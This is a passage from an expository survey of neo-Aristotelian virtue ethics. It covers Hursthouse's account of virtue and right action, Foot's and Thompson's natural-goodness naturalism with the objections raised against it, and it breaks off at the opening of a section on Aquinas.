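They also doubt that only virtues would qualify. For all Hursthouse has shown, being selfish, detached and cautious may benefit people by and large, just as being honest and kind does. There may even be several incompatible kinds of character that each serve people well. Hursthouse had ruled this out in 1991, when she held that there are many kinds of flourishing life but that they all need the same traits, so that mothers need courage as much as soldiers do, and judges cannot live well without kindness. The comparison with smoking does not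 support this claim, because doctors agree that smoking is bad for nearly everyone without concluding that there is only one healthy diet.

### A happiness that already includes virtue

Another defence is to deny that the slave-owner's smiling neighbour lives well. Julia Annas holds that no morally neutral idea of happiness is adequate and that happiness requires virtue. John McDowell, whom Hursthouse follows in rejecting a value-free study of human nature, argues that virtuous people see things correctly, and that they see whatever a virtuous life requires them to give up as "no loss at all". On these views the escaped Nazi is no longer a counterexample, because his comfort and clear conscience are not enough for happiness. The maimed soldier is not a counterexample either if, seen correctly, he has lost nothing. McDowell seems more cautious in later work. He treats happiness as only one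 respect in which a life can be worthwhile, so a virtuous act can still make the agent's life worse in another.

Philosophers call this a moralised notion of happiness. Copp and Sobel object that the claim about benefit then tells us nothing new. It also does not explain why anyone who is not yet virtuous should want this sort of happiness. Gary Watson made a similar objection to grounds stated in moral terms, that they tell us nothing new. Foot claims just that there is a kind of happiness that only goodness can achieve, not that it matters more than every other kind.

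Hursthouse takes a position in between. Unlike the early McDowell, she counts the sacrifices that virtue requires as real losses and expects a flourishing life to be enjoyable in the ordinary sense. But she does not think morality can be justified "from the outside", by facts about flourishing that good and bad people would both recognise. She and Pettigrove explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people with different views of human life can disagree about what real happiness is without sharing any standard that would settle the matter.

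On her view, the argument about benefit is useful mainly to people who already care about being decent and wonder whether they are fools for it. They can look at how honest and generous people live, and if generosity ruined nearly everyone who practised it, even generous people would count that against it. The argument will not convert the Nazi, who can agree that honest people have friendships of a kind he lacks and still prefer his own life. Hursthouse, like Aristotle, therefore cannot explain the virtues by a benefit that everyone already wants.

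### What a virtuous person would do

The other half of Hursthouse's theory is an account of right action, which one can accept without accepting Plato's requirement. *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action* (Swanton 2001) named it the qualified-agent account and noted that Hursthouse added the word "characteristically" in 1996 to her 1991 version. Her book keeps the word, so an action is right if and only if a virtuous agent would *characteristically* do it in the circumstances. "Characteristically" here means "in character". An honest woman who has sat up for a week with a sick child may tell a lie that she would never normally tell, but the lie is not right just because she told it.

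Hursthouse thinks that although few of us are fully virtuous, we can usually work out what a virtuous person would do from a list of the virtues. In her examples, a virtuous person would not lie to gain an advantage she did not deserve, because the lie would be dishonest and unjust. She would stop to help a wounded stranger by the roadside, because that is charitable. She would keep a promise she had made to a dying man, even if breaking it would benefit the living, because she is true to her word.

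Hursthouse calls instructions such as "do what is honest" v-rules, because they use the names of virtues and vices. Most v-rules come from the vices, since, as she and Pettigrove point out, we have rather few words for virtues but a great many for vices, among them feckless, inconsiderate, mercenary, tactless, presumptuous, vindictive and grudging. Trying to avoid these vices gives a person a good deal of guidance about how to act, more than the usual lists of moral rules do.

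Critics complain that such rules are hard to apply, because it takes judgement to see that a joke is tactless or a bargain mercenary. Hursthouse answered in 1991 that acting well *is* hard, and that a moral theory need not be one that any clever adolescent could apply. She borrowed Aristotle's observation that young people can be brilliant at mathematics but are hardly ever wise about how to live, which a theory whose rules demand judgement explains.

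The rules can also conflict. Suppose a man knows that his brother's wife is unfaithful. Honesty and loyalty seem to require him to tell his brother, while kindness seems to require silence. Hursthouse thinks that many such conflicts come from misunderstanding one of the virtues. It may not be kind to keep this sort of truth from anyone, in which case the man can tell his brother without hesitation. She adds that people who believe in moral rules have the same problem. That is true, but the example shows how much depends on the virtuous person's judgement. If the man lacks the wisdom to see whether silence would be kind, the instruction to be kind will not help him.

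In some cases a virtuous person could reasonably choose either of two acts. When Hursthouse first gave the example of two daughters who decide differently about their fathers' life support, she said that both act rightly. This fits awkwardly with the wording of her account, because there may be nothing that a virtuous person *would* do in such a case, only things that she *might* do. In the book Hursthouse says that either act is good, even if neither is right in the sense of required. Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher, offered a neater solution in 1996: an act is right if a virtuously motivated person with a good understanding of the situation *might* do it, and it is a duty if such a person *would* do it.

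Zagzebski's wording deals with ties but has trouble with trivial acts. Copp and Sobel observe that a virtuous person would characteristically take an umbrella when it rains, but nobody does wrong by going without one. Much of what someone would do in character has nothing to do with morality, so "what she would do" cannot by itself identify our duties. The defender needs to add that she would do it because the virtues require it, and then the requirements of the virtues start to explain our duties.

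Tragic dilemmas raise a different problem. A virtuous person may, through no fault of her own, face a choice in which every option is terrible, and by the formula whatever she then does is right. Hursthouse thinks this sounds too approving, so she amends her account to say that such a person can make the right decision although the act itself is too terrible to be called right or good. Copp and Sobel think the amendment unnecessary. They would call the act right in the circumstances and add that a good person will rightly feel haunted by it afterwards. The disagreement has less to do with what the person should do than with how she should think about it later. Hursthouse also warns, in a passage Hennig quotes in *On What a Virtue Is*, that too great a readiness to think one has no choice but to do something terrible is "a mark of vice".

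### What a virtuous person does not know

Thomas Hurka objects that a virtuous person who lacks a crucial piece of information may do something horribly wrong. Swanton develops the point: a brave, just and generous person may know nothing about medicine, law or bringing up children, and there may be people more virtuous than she is, to whom she ought perhaps to defer. Hursthouse could answer that the standard varies with the subject, so that a virtuous agent in medical ethics must know about medicine or listen to people who do.

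Swanton replies that sometimes nobody knows enough. Wise and well-meaning officials might adopt an environmental policy that turns out to be disastrous for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Others might severely restrict genetically modified food out of sensible caution, and so deprive people of cheap and plentiful food that was safe all along. Swanton thinks the officials are blameless, but that we can hardly call their policies right.

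One could reply that the officials acted rightly, because "right" means what it made sense to do with the knowledge available. Theories that judge acts by their results must also choose between actual results and reasonably expected ones. So the objection is not a special problem for virtue ethics, though Hursthouse must still say which sense of "right" she intends.

Hurka himself suggests asking what a *fully informed* virtuous person would do. This solves the problem with the policies but creates new errors. Suppose a patient's stomach pains have a serious cause that nobody has identified. He ought to have some tests. A virtuous person who already knew the cause would skip them and go straight to treatment. Because she knows something he doesn't, she is a poor guide to what he should do.

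### What a virtuous person does not need to do

In 2003 the American philosopher Robert Johnson raised the same sort of difficulty about character. His main example is a habitual liar who is trying to reform and writes down each lie he tells to track his progress. This seems right, and rather admirable, but a virtuous person would not characteristically do it, because an honest person has no lies to write down. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, adds a shopper who should avoid the ice-cream aisle, though a temperate person could safely walk down it. Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, use Ulysses, who is right to have his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he could not resist the Sirens' song. They set out the argument as follows.

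1. Some acts are right for an imperfect person although a fully virtuous person would not do them in any circumstances.
2. If the qualified-agent account is true, then for every right act there are some circumstances in which a fully virtuous person would do it.
3. So the account is false.

It can also be wrong for someone to do what a virtuous person would do. A gracious loser at squash walks over to shake his opponent's hand, but Gary Watson describes a bad-tempered loser who should not try, because he would not be able to control himself when he got there.

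Some defenders reply that Hursthouse was describing only acts that deserve what she calls a "tick of approval", and that the liar's list, though a good idea, does not deserve one. Nieswandt and Hlobil find this unconvincing, because we do praise people who make a serious effort to reform. Even if the reply succeeds, it does not explain what the liar ought to do.

Others answer that he should keep the list under the v-rules, because it would be irresponsible or feckless not to. Nieswandt and Hlobil call this circular. If being responsible means acting as a virtuous person would, we cannot say what is responsible in a situation no virtuous person could be in. The reply works only if we can say what responsibility requires without mentioning the virtuous person, perhaps by asking what the virtue aims at, which is roughly Swanton's theory. But then the account of right action no longer depends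 on what a virtuous person would do.

McAleer suggests instead that an act is wrong if and only if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. Such a person would make no effort to improve, so on this account it is wrong for the rest of us not to try. Nieswandt and Hlobil answer that nobody can be fully vicious, since the same person cannot be both cowardly and rash about the same danger. They add that people with particular vices often do the right thing while acting in character. For example, a thoroughly selfish man who thought somebody had seen him with the purse would hand it back, and that does not make handing it back wrong.

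Tiberius makes a more promising proposal in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*. She defines the right act as the one that accords with a virtuous person's reasons, whether or not a virtuous person would do it. An honest person tells the truth out of respect for others and takes some care of her own character, and the liar who keeps a list is responding to the same considerations. McAleer objects that very different acts can share a reason. In the television series *Dexter*, a serial killer who hunts down unpunished criminals and a police detective who tries to catch murderers both want justice and a safer city. But a virtuous person also has overwhelming reasons against murder, and Dexter's killings do not accord with those. McAleer's more general worry is harder to dismiss. Unless we describe the reasons rather vaguely, it is not clear that someone acquiring honesty and someone keeping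 it have the same reason to act.

Nieswandt and Hlobil's own solution relies on the fact that people can have dispositions they never show. They argue that a virtuous person is disposed to protect herself against temptation if she should ever become weak, even though she never does. To find out what Ulysses should do, we ask what someone who is actually virtuous would do in his place, where she might no longer be virtuous. This keeps Hursthouse's formula and blocks the second step of the argument against it. The solution is most plausible for partial failures. A woman who had lost her self-control around wine could still have the good sense to keep none in the house. It is less clear that a woman who had become a thorough liar would still want to reform, since she would also have stopped caring about honesty.

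### The virtuous person as an adviser

Copp and Sobel consider a simpler repair, which borrows a strategy from the philosopher Peter Railton. We ask what an informed virtuous person would want the agent to do, taking him as he is, rather than what she would do in his place. She would want the liar to keep his list, Ulysses to have himself tied up and the bad-tempered squash player to go straight to the changing room. She would also want the patient to have his tests, since she knows the cause of his pain but knows that he does not. This handles every example so far, and Copp and Sobel accept that the formula may be true, since an informed virtuous person would never want anyone to act wrongly.

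Copp and Sobel deny that what a virtuous person would want you to do explains why an act is right. In the *Euthyphro*, Plato has Socrates ask whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. One can likewise ask whether a virtuous adviser wants you to do something because it is right, or whether it is right because she wants it. If someone is drowning and you can save her at no risk, Copp and Sobel say that you ought to save her because otherwise a life will be wasted. A virtuous person, they say, would want you to save her for the same reason, so that wish adds nothing to the explanation. They compare virtue to a telescope, which detects moral features that are already there, and they take Hursthouse to treat it as a searchlight, without which there would be no such features.

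Hursthouse defines right action in terms of the virtuous agent, but she does not try to define benefit, harm or what is worthwhile in the same way, and she says that a charitable person must understand them correctly. So she can agree that a drowning is terrible whether or not a virtuous person sees it, while holding that the right thing to do about it depends on what a virtuous agent would do.

In the case of the drowning woman, that verdict is so obvious that the adviser seems unnecessary. She matters more when considerations conflict, as they do for the man who knows about his brother's wife. Hursthouse can say that no formula settles how much each consideration should count, and that the correct decision just is the one a wise and kind person would reach. Copp and Sobel would answer that such a person decides well because she notices how much each consideration matters. Both sides expect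 the same advice from her, so more examples of good advice will not settle their disagreement about whether there is a correct weighting for her to notice.

### The returned purse

Under Plato's requirement, the frightened man may have lost nothing on this occasion by being the sort of man he is, since he gave up the money as an honest man would have done. Over a lifetime, though, he should do worse than an honest man. He has to work out each time whether anyone is watching, and sooner or later he will misjudge it, while an honest man has less to hide and keeps his friends' trust. This is plausible for someone governed by fear, but less so for a cool-headed man who keeps only the purses he finds in empty streets and deals honestly with everyone he knows. Hursthouse can treat him as an exception, though a predictable one, or she can say that decent people would not want such a life for their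 children, though he may agree with that and still keep the purses.

*Accidental Rightness* (Van Zyl, 2009) discusses a very similar case. Joe, a doctor, sees a man choking in a restaurant and keeps eating his steak. Then he realizes that a death would spoil his meal and that a rescue would impress the other diners, so he saves the man's life. As with the return of the purse, whether Joe's act meets Hursthouse's formula depends on whether the description of the act includes his motive. Later in her book, Hursthouse says that acting virtuously requires acting for the right reasons, which suggests that neither Joe nor the frightened man acted virtuously.

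The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that a man who pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences does the right thing, but that his act is not morally good. Van Zyl thinks this distinction removes most of the disagreement. Ross uses "right" for what a person ought to do, while Hursthouse often uses it for acting well. She admits that she speaks of "right action" only "under pressure", because other philosophers do. The frightened man does the right thing in Ross's sense but not in Hursthouse's stricter sense, because he acts for the wrong reason.

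Van Zyl concludes that a complete theory must explain both obligation and acting well, and that virtue ethicists will have more trouble with the first than their rivals will have with the second. Hursthouse can use the virtuous adviser to explain obligation. The adviser would know all about the man's fear and still want him to give the purse back, so he ought to give it back. But the natural explanation for why she would want this is that the money belongs to the stranger, which was a reason to return it before anyone consulted her.

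## Foot and Thompson: human nature as the standard

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but bees need stings because a hive could not defend itself without them. The British philosopher Peter Geach said that human beings need virtues in the same way. Courage may get a brave man killed, but people still need it. On this view a trait can make someone a good human being even when it does that person no good, so it is no objection that a few careful cheats prosper. Hursthouse makes the idea that virtues make someone a good human being the second part of Plato's requirement. Philippa Foot develops the view in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argues that vice is a natural defect, of the same general sort as weak roots in an oak or poor night vision in an owl.

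Foot came to this view slowly. She told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that news of the concentration camps had turned her to moral philosophy in 1945. The leading theories of the time treated moral judgements as expressions of attitude. On these theories, someone arguing with a Nazi could express a different attitude but could not be right where the Nazi was wrong. Foot thought this had to be false, though for years she could say little about what made a moral judgement true. One clue came from Aquinas, who counts talkativeness as a vice. This struck her as extraordinary, and she asked a pupil why talkativeness should be a vice. The pupil answered that people who are always talking have no time to think. When a young man suggested after a lecture that his girlfriend might not need to think, Foot told him that everybody does. Her answer bases a claim about a vice on a claim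 about what human beings need, and *Natural Goodness* tries to explain what sort of claim that is.

### Good dentists and good roots

The argument begins with a point about grammar that Foot took from Geach. A red car is a car and it is red, and someone who cannot tell a car from a van can still see the colour. "Good" works differently, because a good dentist may be a hopeless brain surgeon, so we cannot split "he is a good dentist" into "he is a dentist" and "he is good". According to Hacker-Wright, in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, Foot would hold up a scrap of paper in front of an audience, ask whether it was good, and offer to pass it round for a closer look. Looking closely is no use until somebody says what the paper is meant to be good as.

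The philosopher Charles Pigden objects that a nuclear missile that works perfectly is bad, though it is not a bad missile. Hacker-Wright answers on Foot's behalf that the missile is bad for human beings, or else that nobody could act well in using it. This seems a fair reply, but it depends on an idea of human goodness that Foot still has to supply.

Foot uses the term natural goodness for goodness that depends on a thing's own needs rather than on people's purposes. A rider may call a horse good because it carries him as he wants, but an oak's roots are good if they do what the oak needs, whether or not anybody wants the tree. She thinks only living things have natural goodness. A river can disappoint a farmer, but it has no needs, so it cannot be defective in its own right.

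### Cats have four legs

Judging an oak's roots requires some knowledge of how oaks live. Foot took her account of this knowledge from her former student Michael Thompson. His *The Representation of Life* (1995) examines statements such as "the domestic cat has four legs", which are found in field guides and nature documentaries. This statement does not mean that all cats have four legs, since some have lost one. Nor are such statements claims about most members of a species. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, yet most mayflies die long before they can breed. Anscombe had noticed the same feature in "human beings have thirty-two teeth", which is true although few people have the full set.

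These statements also combine in a way that statistics do not. If six pupils in a class of ten play chess and six swim, then most play chess and most swim, but as few as two may do both. But if the bobcat breeds in spring, and the bobcat nurses its young for several weeks, then the bobcat does both. Combining many such statements would give a long, true description of the bobcat that no individual bobcat has ever fitted.

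Thompson denies that statements such as "the horse has four legs" hold only "under normal conditions", as water is liquid under normal conditions. The conditions we call normal for water, such as room temperature, are normal for us and not for water, so mentioning them adds nothing to our knowledge of water. If bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, by contrast, that is one more fact about how bobcats live. He also denies that "the horse has four legs" means that every properly constituted horse has four legs. A horse could satisfy any vet and still lack many features that a naturalist attributes to horses, and probably no horse has ever been as it should be in *every* respect.

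He concludes that we cannot reduce these statements to any other kind. They describe a life form, which is roughly a species considered as a way of living. They are factual, and yet together with a fact about an individual they yield a verdict on it:

1. The domestic cat has four legs.
2. This cat does not have four legs.
3. So this cat is defective in not having four legs.

Thompson argues that a description of how cats live applies to each individual cat, unlike a fashion that someone can ignore, because nobody can describe an individual as living without having its life form in mind. Cell division, for example, is reproduction in a bacterium but part of growth and self-maintenance in a human being, and we cannot tell which by looking at a dividing cell. Even saying that a cat is eating relies on some idea of how cats live, so judging the cat by that idea does not impose an outside standard.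 This is a good argument for cats, but it does not show that a natural defect is bad in any further sense, since a mosquito with faulty mouthparts is defective and nobody minds.

Foot narrows the inference, which Thompson himself calls simple-minded. In plants and animals, she counts only the features by which members of the species develop, keep themselves alive and reproduce. A peacock without a bright tail is defective, because he needs it to get a mate. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head is merely unusual because, as far as Foot knew, the patch plays no part in the bird's life. She admitted to Voorhoeve that teeth are not the best example, since people can chew with fewer than thirty-two. She also allowed that the standard changes when a way of life does, so that foxes living in towns need speed less. But it does not change for every odd situation. A predator in a zoo might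 get on better without its fierceness, but the lack of it would still be a defect.

### The rational will

Owls need to see in the dark and people do not, so an owl that cannot do so has defective eyes, but a person who cannot does not. Foot thinks that courage and honesty fit the same pattern, except that when we call someone a good human being we are judging her will, meaning how she responds to reasons when she chooses and acts, and not her eyesight or memory. Foot says that animals go for the good thing they see, while human beings "go for what they see as good". Human beings can therefore fail in a way that owls cannot, by not recognising what they have reason to do. Foot restricts moral criticism to what is voluntary, so it does not apply to someone whose disability prevents her from reasoning at all.

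On Foot's account, what human beings need determines which considerations a person of good will recognises as reasons. Her main example, which follows Anscombe, is promising. People depend on getting others to do things, often without being able to force them or rely on their affection. Parents, for example, may want to be sure that someone will look after their children if they die. Promises meet this need only if people treat having promised as a reason to act, even when it would suit them to forget it.

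Foot illustrates this with a story from the memoirs of the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. The explorer Miklouho-Maclay had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day he found the man asleep and was badly tempted, since the servant would never have known, but he kept his word. The photograph would have done no obvious harm, so the results of that one act don't easily explain why he was right. Foot looks instead at the trait of trustworthiness. Human beings need to be able to trust one another, and someone who keeps promises only when he might be caught breaking them is like a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. This need makes trustworthiness a virtue, but the explorer was thinking of his promise, not of the need.

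Foot came to believe that an untrustworthy person acts against reason, but she had earlier held a different view. In a 1972 paper she compared morality with etiquette and concluded that a man who cares nothing for morality may be a villain without being irrational. She later thought this quite wrong. In *Philippa Foot*, a magazine interview, she told Lewis that a young smoker has a reason to stop even if the thought of cancer doesn't bother him, so a person can have a reason without caring about it. She sees no ground for accepting this about prudence and denying it about justice. A follower of her earlier view could answer that the smoker will care when he is ill, whereas the promise-breaker may never care. The comparison suggests that reasons need not depend on present desires, but it does not by itself show that everybody has moral reasons.

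Foot gives the example of a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death because he refused to join the SS. If rationality means getting what one wants or what benefits one, his choice looks doubtful. Foot took this as evidence against such theories of rationality rather than against the boy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains. She thought a theory of rational choice should fit our judgements about good choices, including our moral judgements.

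### Hursthouse's four ends

Foot gives no general procedure for deciding whether human beings need a particular trait. Hursthouse tries to provide one in *On Virtue Ethics*. She says that experts judge a social animal such as a wolf by how well its parts, reactions, actions and emotions serve four ends in the way characteristic of its species: the animal's own survival, the continuance of its species, its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. In human beings, the features that matter ethically are mostly character traits. Honesty does well by this test, since people who can rely on one another live together more easily.

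Wolves have a characteristic way of living, but human beings live in a great many ways. Hursthouse thinks the only way of living characteristic of all humans is "a rational way", meaning any way of going on that we can *rightly* see as good. She accepts that very few people may actually live like this. A naturalist therefore could not discover our characteristic way of life by watching us, though he could discover a wolf's by watching wolves.

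Hursthouse argues that the four ends still limit what can count as a virtue. Her example is the benevolence Peter Singer recommends, which takes no account of species. She concludes, with some hesitation, that it could not be a virtue, because it seems unlikely to serve the survival of our species, or the good functioning of human groups, as well as a benevolence that puts human beings first.

Copp and Sobel think that this example defeats Hursthouse's theory. She also says that nature cannot determine how a rational creature should be. If failing to serve the four ends is enough to disqualify Singer's benevolence, nature does determine how we should be. If it is not enough, the four ends have no authority, and her theory reduces to the claim that we should do what we can rightly see ourselves as having reason to do. She might reply that nature sets limits and reason chooses within them.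 She would then have to explain why reason should respect those limits, since Singer's followers already know that extending benevolence to animals does less for human beings and do not regard this as a fault.

Copp and Sobel raise a more serious objection to Hursthouse's test. Suppose we met creatures of another species who were as rational and as nice as we are. By her test, they argue, we would be morally defective if we did not exploit them whenever that served the four ends. Hursthouse could reply that people who did so would soon treat one another callously, but this makes the wrong done to the creatures depend on its effects on us. The objection has less force against Foot, because she never adopts the four ends as a test of human character.

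### Biologists and snails

The comparison with animals has difficulties even before anyone applies it to people. Copp and Sobel point out that experts on animals use different standards. An evolutionary biologist may think that an animal functions well when it does whatever is likely to pass on most of its genes, which may mean caring for close relatives and ignoring the rest of the species. A vet who looked after animals as a doctor looks after patients might regret an alarm call that drew a hawk towards the caller, whereas Hursthouse would count the call in the animal's favour. None of these experts judges animals by their usefulness to human beings. If Hursthouse and Foot choose their standard because it most resembles human moral judgement, the comparison with animals gives that judgement no independent support.

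Defenders reply that Foot never meant to compete with evolutionary biology. Settegast (2019), in *Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, observes that her early critics interpreted her in terms of scientific biology and, unsurprisingly, found her views inadequate. When Foot says that a peacock's tail has a function, she is describing the part it plays in a peacock's life now, not how it evolved. Micah Lott and others add that biologists rely on life-form statements themselves, because they must recognise something as feeding or reproducing before they can explain how it came to do so. Tim Lewens disagreed in 2020, treating life forms as at most a useful aid to research.

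Even if Lott is right, biologists can also judge the same animal by other standards. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, accepts that an organism can belong to several kinds, including one whose function is to spread genes. He thinks Foot's critics should ask why she gives priority to the species as she understands it. One answer he defends is that a creature belongs to the other kinds only because it already belongs to its species.

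Another objection is that Foot and Hursthouse come close to treating every difference as a defect. Slowness is not a defect in snails, because they escape predators by hiding in their shells. Copp and Sobel imagine a snail whose shell is much stronger than normal but no heavier, and another that can outrun one of its predators. The first has a wonderful shell and the second is no worse for its speed, so a feature can be good without being typical. Foot can easily accept that the strong shell is good, since it does what snails' shells are for. It would be harder for her to accept that a deer that escaped predators by camouflage was good, because deer escape by running. Land, who takes the example from Reid Blackman, thinks that Foot must deny that such a deer is naturally good. Otherwise she would be judging deer only by survival and reproduction, and the way they live would no longer matter.

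Many people would worry about a theory that condemned unusual human lives, and Foot saw the danger. She held that being unable to have children is a defect, as it would be in any animal, but that choosing to have none, or choosing celibacy, is not a defective choice, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Thompson likewise makes fun of critics who expect the theory to go on to prove that contraception is "wrong" because it is "unnatural". This keeps the theory humane, but the further human good moves away from survival and reproduction, the less we can learn about it from owls and oaks. Land doubts that we can know what the theory requires us to know. A common human trait might help people only by accident, and since Foot does not say exactly what human life is for, it is hard to tell which traits serve that purpose.

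Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, opposes what he calls an "exaggerated empiricism" about our knowledge of the human life form. We learn about cats by observing them, but we also know the human life form by living it. In an appendix on Foot in *The Representation of Life*, he says that it must be "given to us from inside" that justice is a reason for human beings, and that treating it as a reason is part of what makes us the sort of animal we are. He candidly accepts that our confidence in justice must then, at a certain level, be groundless. On this view we don't need to find honesty by observation, but we also can't expect the study of human nature to settle an argument with someone who sincerely doubts that justice matters.

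### Why the species and not the rational being?

Hursthouse evaluates people as human beings, but they are also mammals, sentient beings and rational agents. Copp and Sobel see no reason why species should settle which of a person's traits are good. The obvious alternative standard is rational agency, which Kantian theories rely on.

Thompson answers that the standard of good reasoning could differ between rational species, just as the standard of good sight differs between sighted ones. A cat that cannot see a tomato ripening has normal eyes, but a human who cannot see it does not. Members of one species might use reason only to satisfy their appetites, and members of another might also look after their own long-term interests but care about nothing else. Foot claims only that humans are not like this. Her theory allows for such creatures, and indifference to justice would not be a sign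 of poor reasoning in them.

This makes the theory more modest than it first appears. Foot agrees with the cynic that there could be rational beings for whom justice was no reason to act, and disputes only his description of human beings. People criticise one another's choices as unjust without first asking what the chooser wanted, and Thompson counts this as evidence for Foot's view. The cynic will reply that people do this because it is useful to them, and it is hard to see what further fact about human life would show which side is right.

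### The reasoning wolf

John McDowell raised a deeper difficulty in his 1995 essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism". Wolves need to hunt together, and an ordinary wolf simply joins in. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason and can now wonder whether to do its part or to idle through the hunt and still take a share of the meat. If told that wolves need to co-operate, it can agree that this is true of wolves in general and still ask what it has to do with its own decision. McDowell concludes that when an animal acquires reason, the nature of its species "abdicates" its authority over what the animal does. A human being who hears that people need honesty can ask the same question as the wolf.

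Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, argue that such objections misread Foot. Foot says the question is whether we have reason to aim at the things a good human being aims at, such as keeping faith and doing people good. Her critics instead take her to hold that we ought to be good human beings and should therefore aim at whatever promotes the characteristic human life, and they ask why anyone should care about that.

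Their reply depends on separating a reason for doing something from an explanation of why it is a reason. If someone helped me get a job, that is a reason for me to thank her. Foot would explain that it is a reason because human beings cannot get on well together unless they respond to reasons like this. But I do not need to add that explanation to my reason before I can thank her. Similarly, a woman who draws a valid inference is justified in her conclusion even if she cannot prove that the inference is valid. If she had to add the proof as an extra premise, she would need another proof for the new inference, and so on, and she would never reach her conclusion.

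The wolf may be asking for a reason to hunt, and we can tell it that the others are relying on it. If it agrees that this is a conclusive reason and still asks why it should hunt, Foot would say that it no longer means anything by "should". Or it may be asking why the others' reliance counts as a reason. The answer is then a theory about how wolves live, and Hlobil and Nieswandt hold that a theory has to be true but does not have to motivate anyone.

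This distinction works well against critics who think that Foot wants us to be motivated by the thought of our species. It has less force against McDowell, who can accept it and still doubt that the needs of wolves determine what this wolf has reason to do. Hlobil and Nieswandt answer that he must then be relying on some other standard of reasoning, one that reason can recognise from within, and that Foot denies any such standard exists. They call the result a stalemate. They also concede that we cannot pick out flourishing human beings to study unless we already know something about good reasoning, which we learn mainly through our upbringing. If they are right, Foot can tell the Nazi that he is wrong, as she wanted to in 1945, but she cannot prove it to him from facts that he already accepts.

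### A Confucian answer to Watson

Gary Watson's two dilemmas still apply. Explaining virtue by something else seems to make it secondary, and the facts that explain it seem either too neutral to favour honesty or already moral. Yong Huang, a scholar of Chinese philosophy, thinks that Zhu Xi escapes these dilemmas but that Aristotle and his modern followers do not. Zhu Xi (1130–1200) systematised neo-Confucianism, the revived form of Confucian thought that dominated China for centuries.

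Zhu Xi built on a passage in which Mencius says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity before thinking of a reward or of what the neighbours might say. Mencius regarded this feeling as the beginning of humaneness, and he found similar beginnings of rightness, propriety and wisdom in other feelings. Zhu Xi held that these four virtues *are* human nature. He thought that we cannot observe our nature directly but can infer it from the feelings it produces, as we infer a clear spring from a clear stream.

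On this account, human nature explains why humaneness is a virtue, but virtue is not secondary, because human nature itself consists of virtues. The account is also supposed to avoid the second dilemma, because it describes what human beings are really like, with evidence in feelings that everyone has, and that description is also a guide to how to live. Its weak point is the evidence, because people feel pity for the child but also feel envy, and some enjoy a rival's fall. Zhu Xi attributed such impulses to the physical stuff each person is made of, which can cloud our nature as mud clouds water. A sceptic will ask how he knows that pity shows our nature while envy comes from the physical stuff. If he answers that pity is good, he faces the second dilemma again.

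### Wrong kinds of act

Foot thought that morality includes, besides the virtues, a system of rights and duties that we cannot simply derive from them. She did not hold that an act is right if a good human being would do it, though a reader of *Natural Goodness* might expect her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she refused to call herself a virtue ethicist. She was sympathetic to John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who look for moral principles that people could agree on under suitable conditions.

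Foot's work on rights relies on pairs of cases. In one case, a driver on his way to save one person from the rising tide sees five others in danger and can't save them all. He may go to the five. In the other, he can reach the five only by driving over somebody lying in the way, and he may not do that. If he saves the five, one person dies in either case, but in the second he would start the process that kills that person, whereas in the first he would only fail to stop it. Foot infers that the right not to suffer interference is generally stronger than the right to receive help. Her better-known case of the runaway trolley, from 1967, fits this explanation. Whether the driver stays on course towards five people or steers towards one, he will violate somebody's right against interference, so he should violate as few such rights as possible.

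Foot also thought some kinds of act are wrong in themselves. She told Lewis that no circumstances could justify torture, and that anyone who torments children for fun has a vice, in any age or culture. She objected to Nietzsche's idea, which she called "poisonous", that we should judge actions by the nature of the person who does them and not by their type. Her view therefore differs somewhat from any theory that explains the rightness of an act by the character behind it.

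Foot thought that torture was always wrong but that most moral requirements were less strict. A captured soldier may lie to save himself, and someone may break a trivial promise to take an opportunity they have wanted for years. What is right can also differ between nomads and city-dwellers, who need different things from one another. However, a rule with no exceptions is difficult to derive from human needs. People certainly need one another to be horrified by torture, but someone who would torture only to prevent an enormous catastrophe might meet that need nearly as well. Foot's absolute ban on torture therefore seems to need further support.

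### The returned purse

In a passage quoted by The Philosophers' Magazine, Foot considers a stranger who comes upon us while we are asleep. She says our way of life depends on his not thinking it all right to kill us or take the tools we need for the next day's work. A woman who has dropped her purse without noticing is nearly as helpless as the sleeper. She needs the person behind her to treat the fact that it is hers as a reason to give it back. The frightened man does not see it as a reason, or does not see it as enough of one, so his will is defective even though he did the right thing.

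This explains what is wrong with him without predicting that he will come to a bad end. The cool-headed man who keeps only the purses he finds in empty streets is also defective, however well he lives. He is defective even if society can survive a few people like him, just as a bee without a sting is defective even if the hive can survive a few of them.

He has a better defence if he is scrupulously honest with his own people and robs only outsiders. Many human groups have lived more or less like that, some for a long time. Foot can say that they lived badly, but only by relying on a view of good human life that already includes fairness to strangers. Watson's second dilemma predicts this difficulty, and the examples of the bees and the wolves don't resolve it.

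Foot can say more definitely whether the frightened man acted rightly. In *Natural Goodness* she follows Aquinas in saying that an act may be bad because of what is done, because of its purpose, or because the agent believes it is wrong, and that any one of these faults is enough. Returning lost property is a good kind of act, the wish to stay out of trouble is not a wicked purpose, and nothing suggests that he thought he was doing wrong. He therefore did what he should have done, and the fault lies in his will. If he had kept the purse, he would have violated the woman's rights, and a better character would not have made that right.

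## Aquinas and natural law: traits that perfect human powers

Foot took her list of the ways an act can be bad from Thomas Aquinas, an Italian friar who taught theology in Paris and Naples in the thirteenth century. Aquinas wrote a commentary on the *Nicomachean Ethics* and agreed with most of it, including the function argument. But he explains more precisely than Aristotle what makes a trait a virtue, and he connects the virtues with a law that he thinks God has made known to everyone through reason. His longest work, the *Summa Theologiae*, consists of questions divided into articles. In each article he lists objections to his own view, argues for it, and answers the objections.

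### A power at its best

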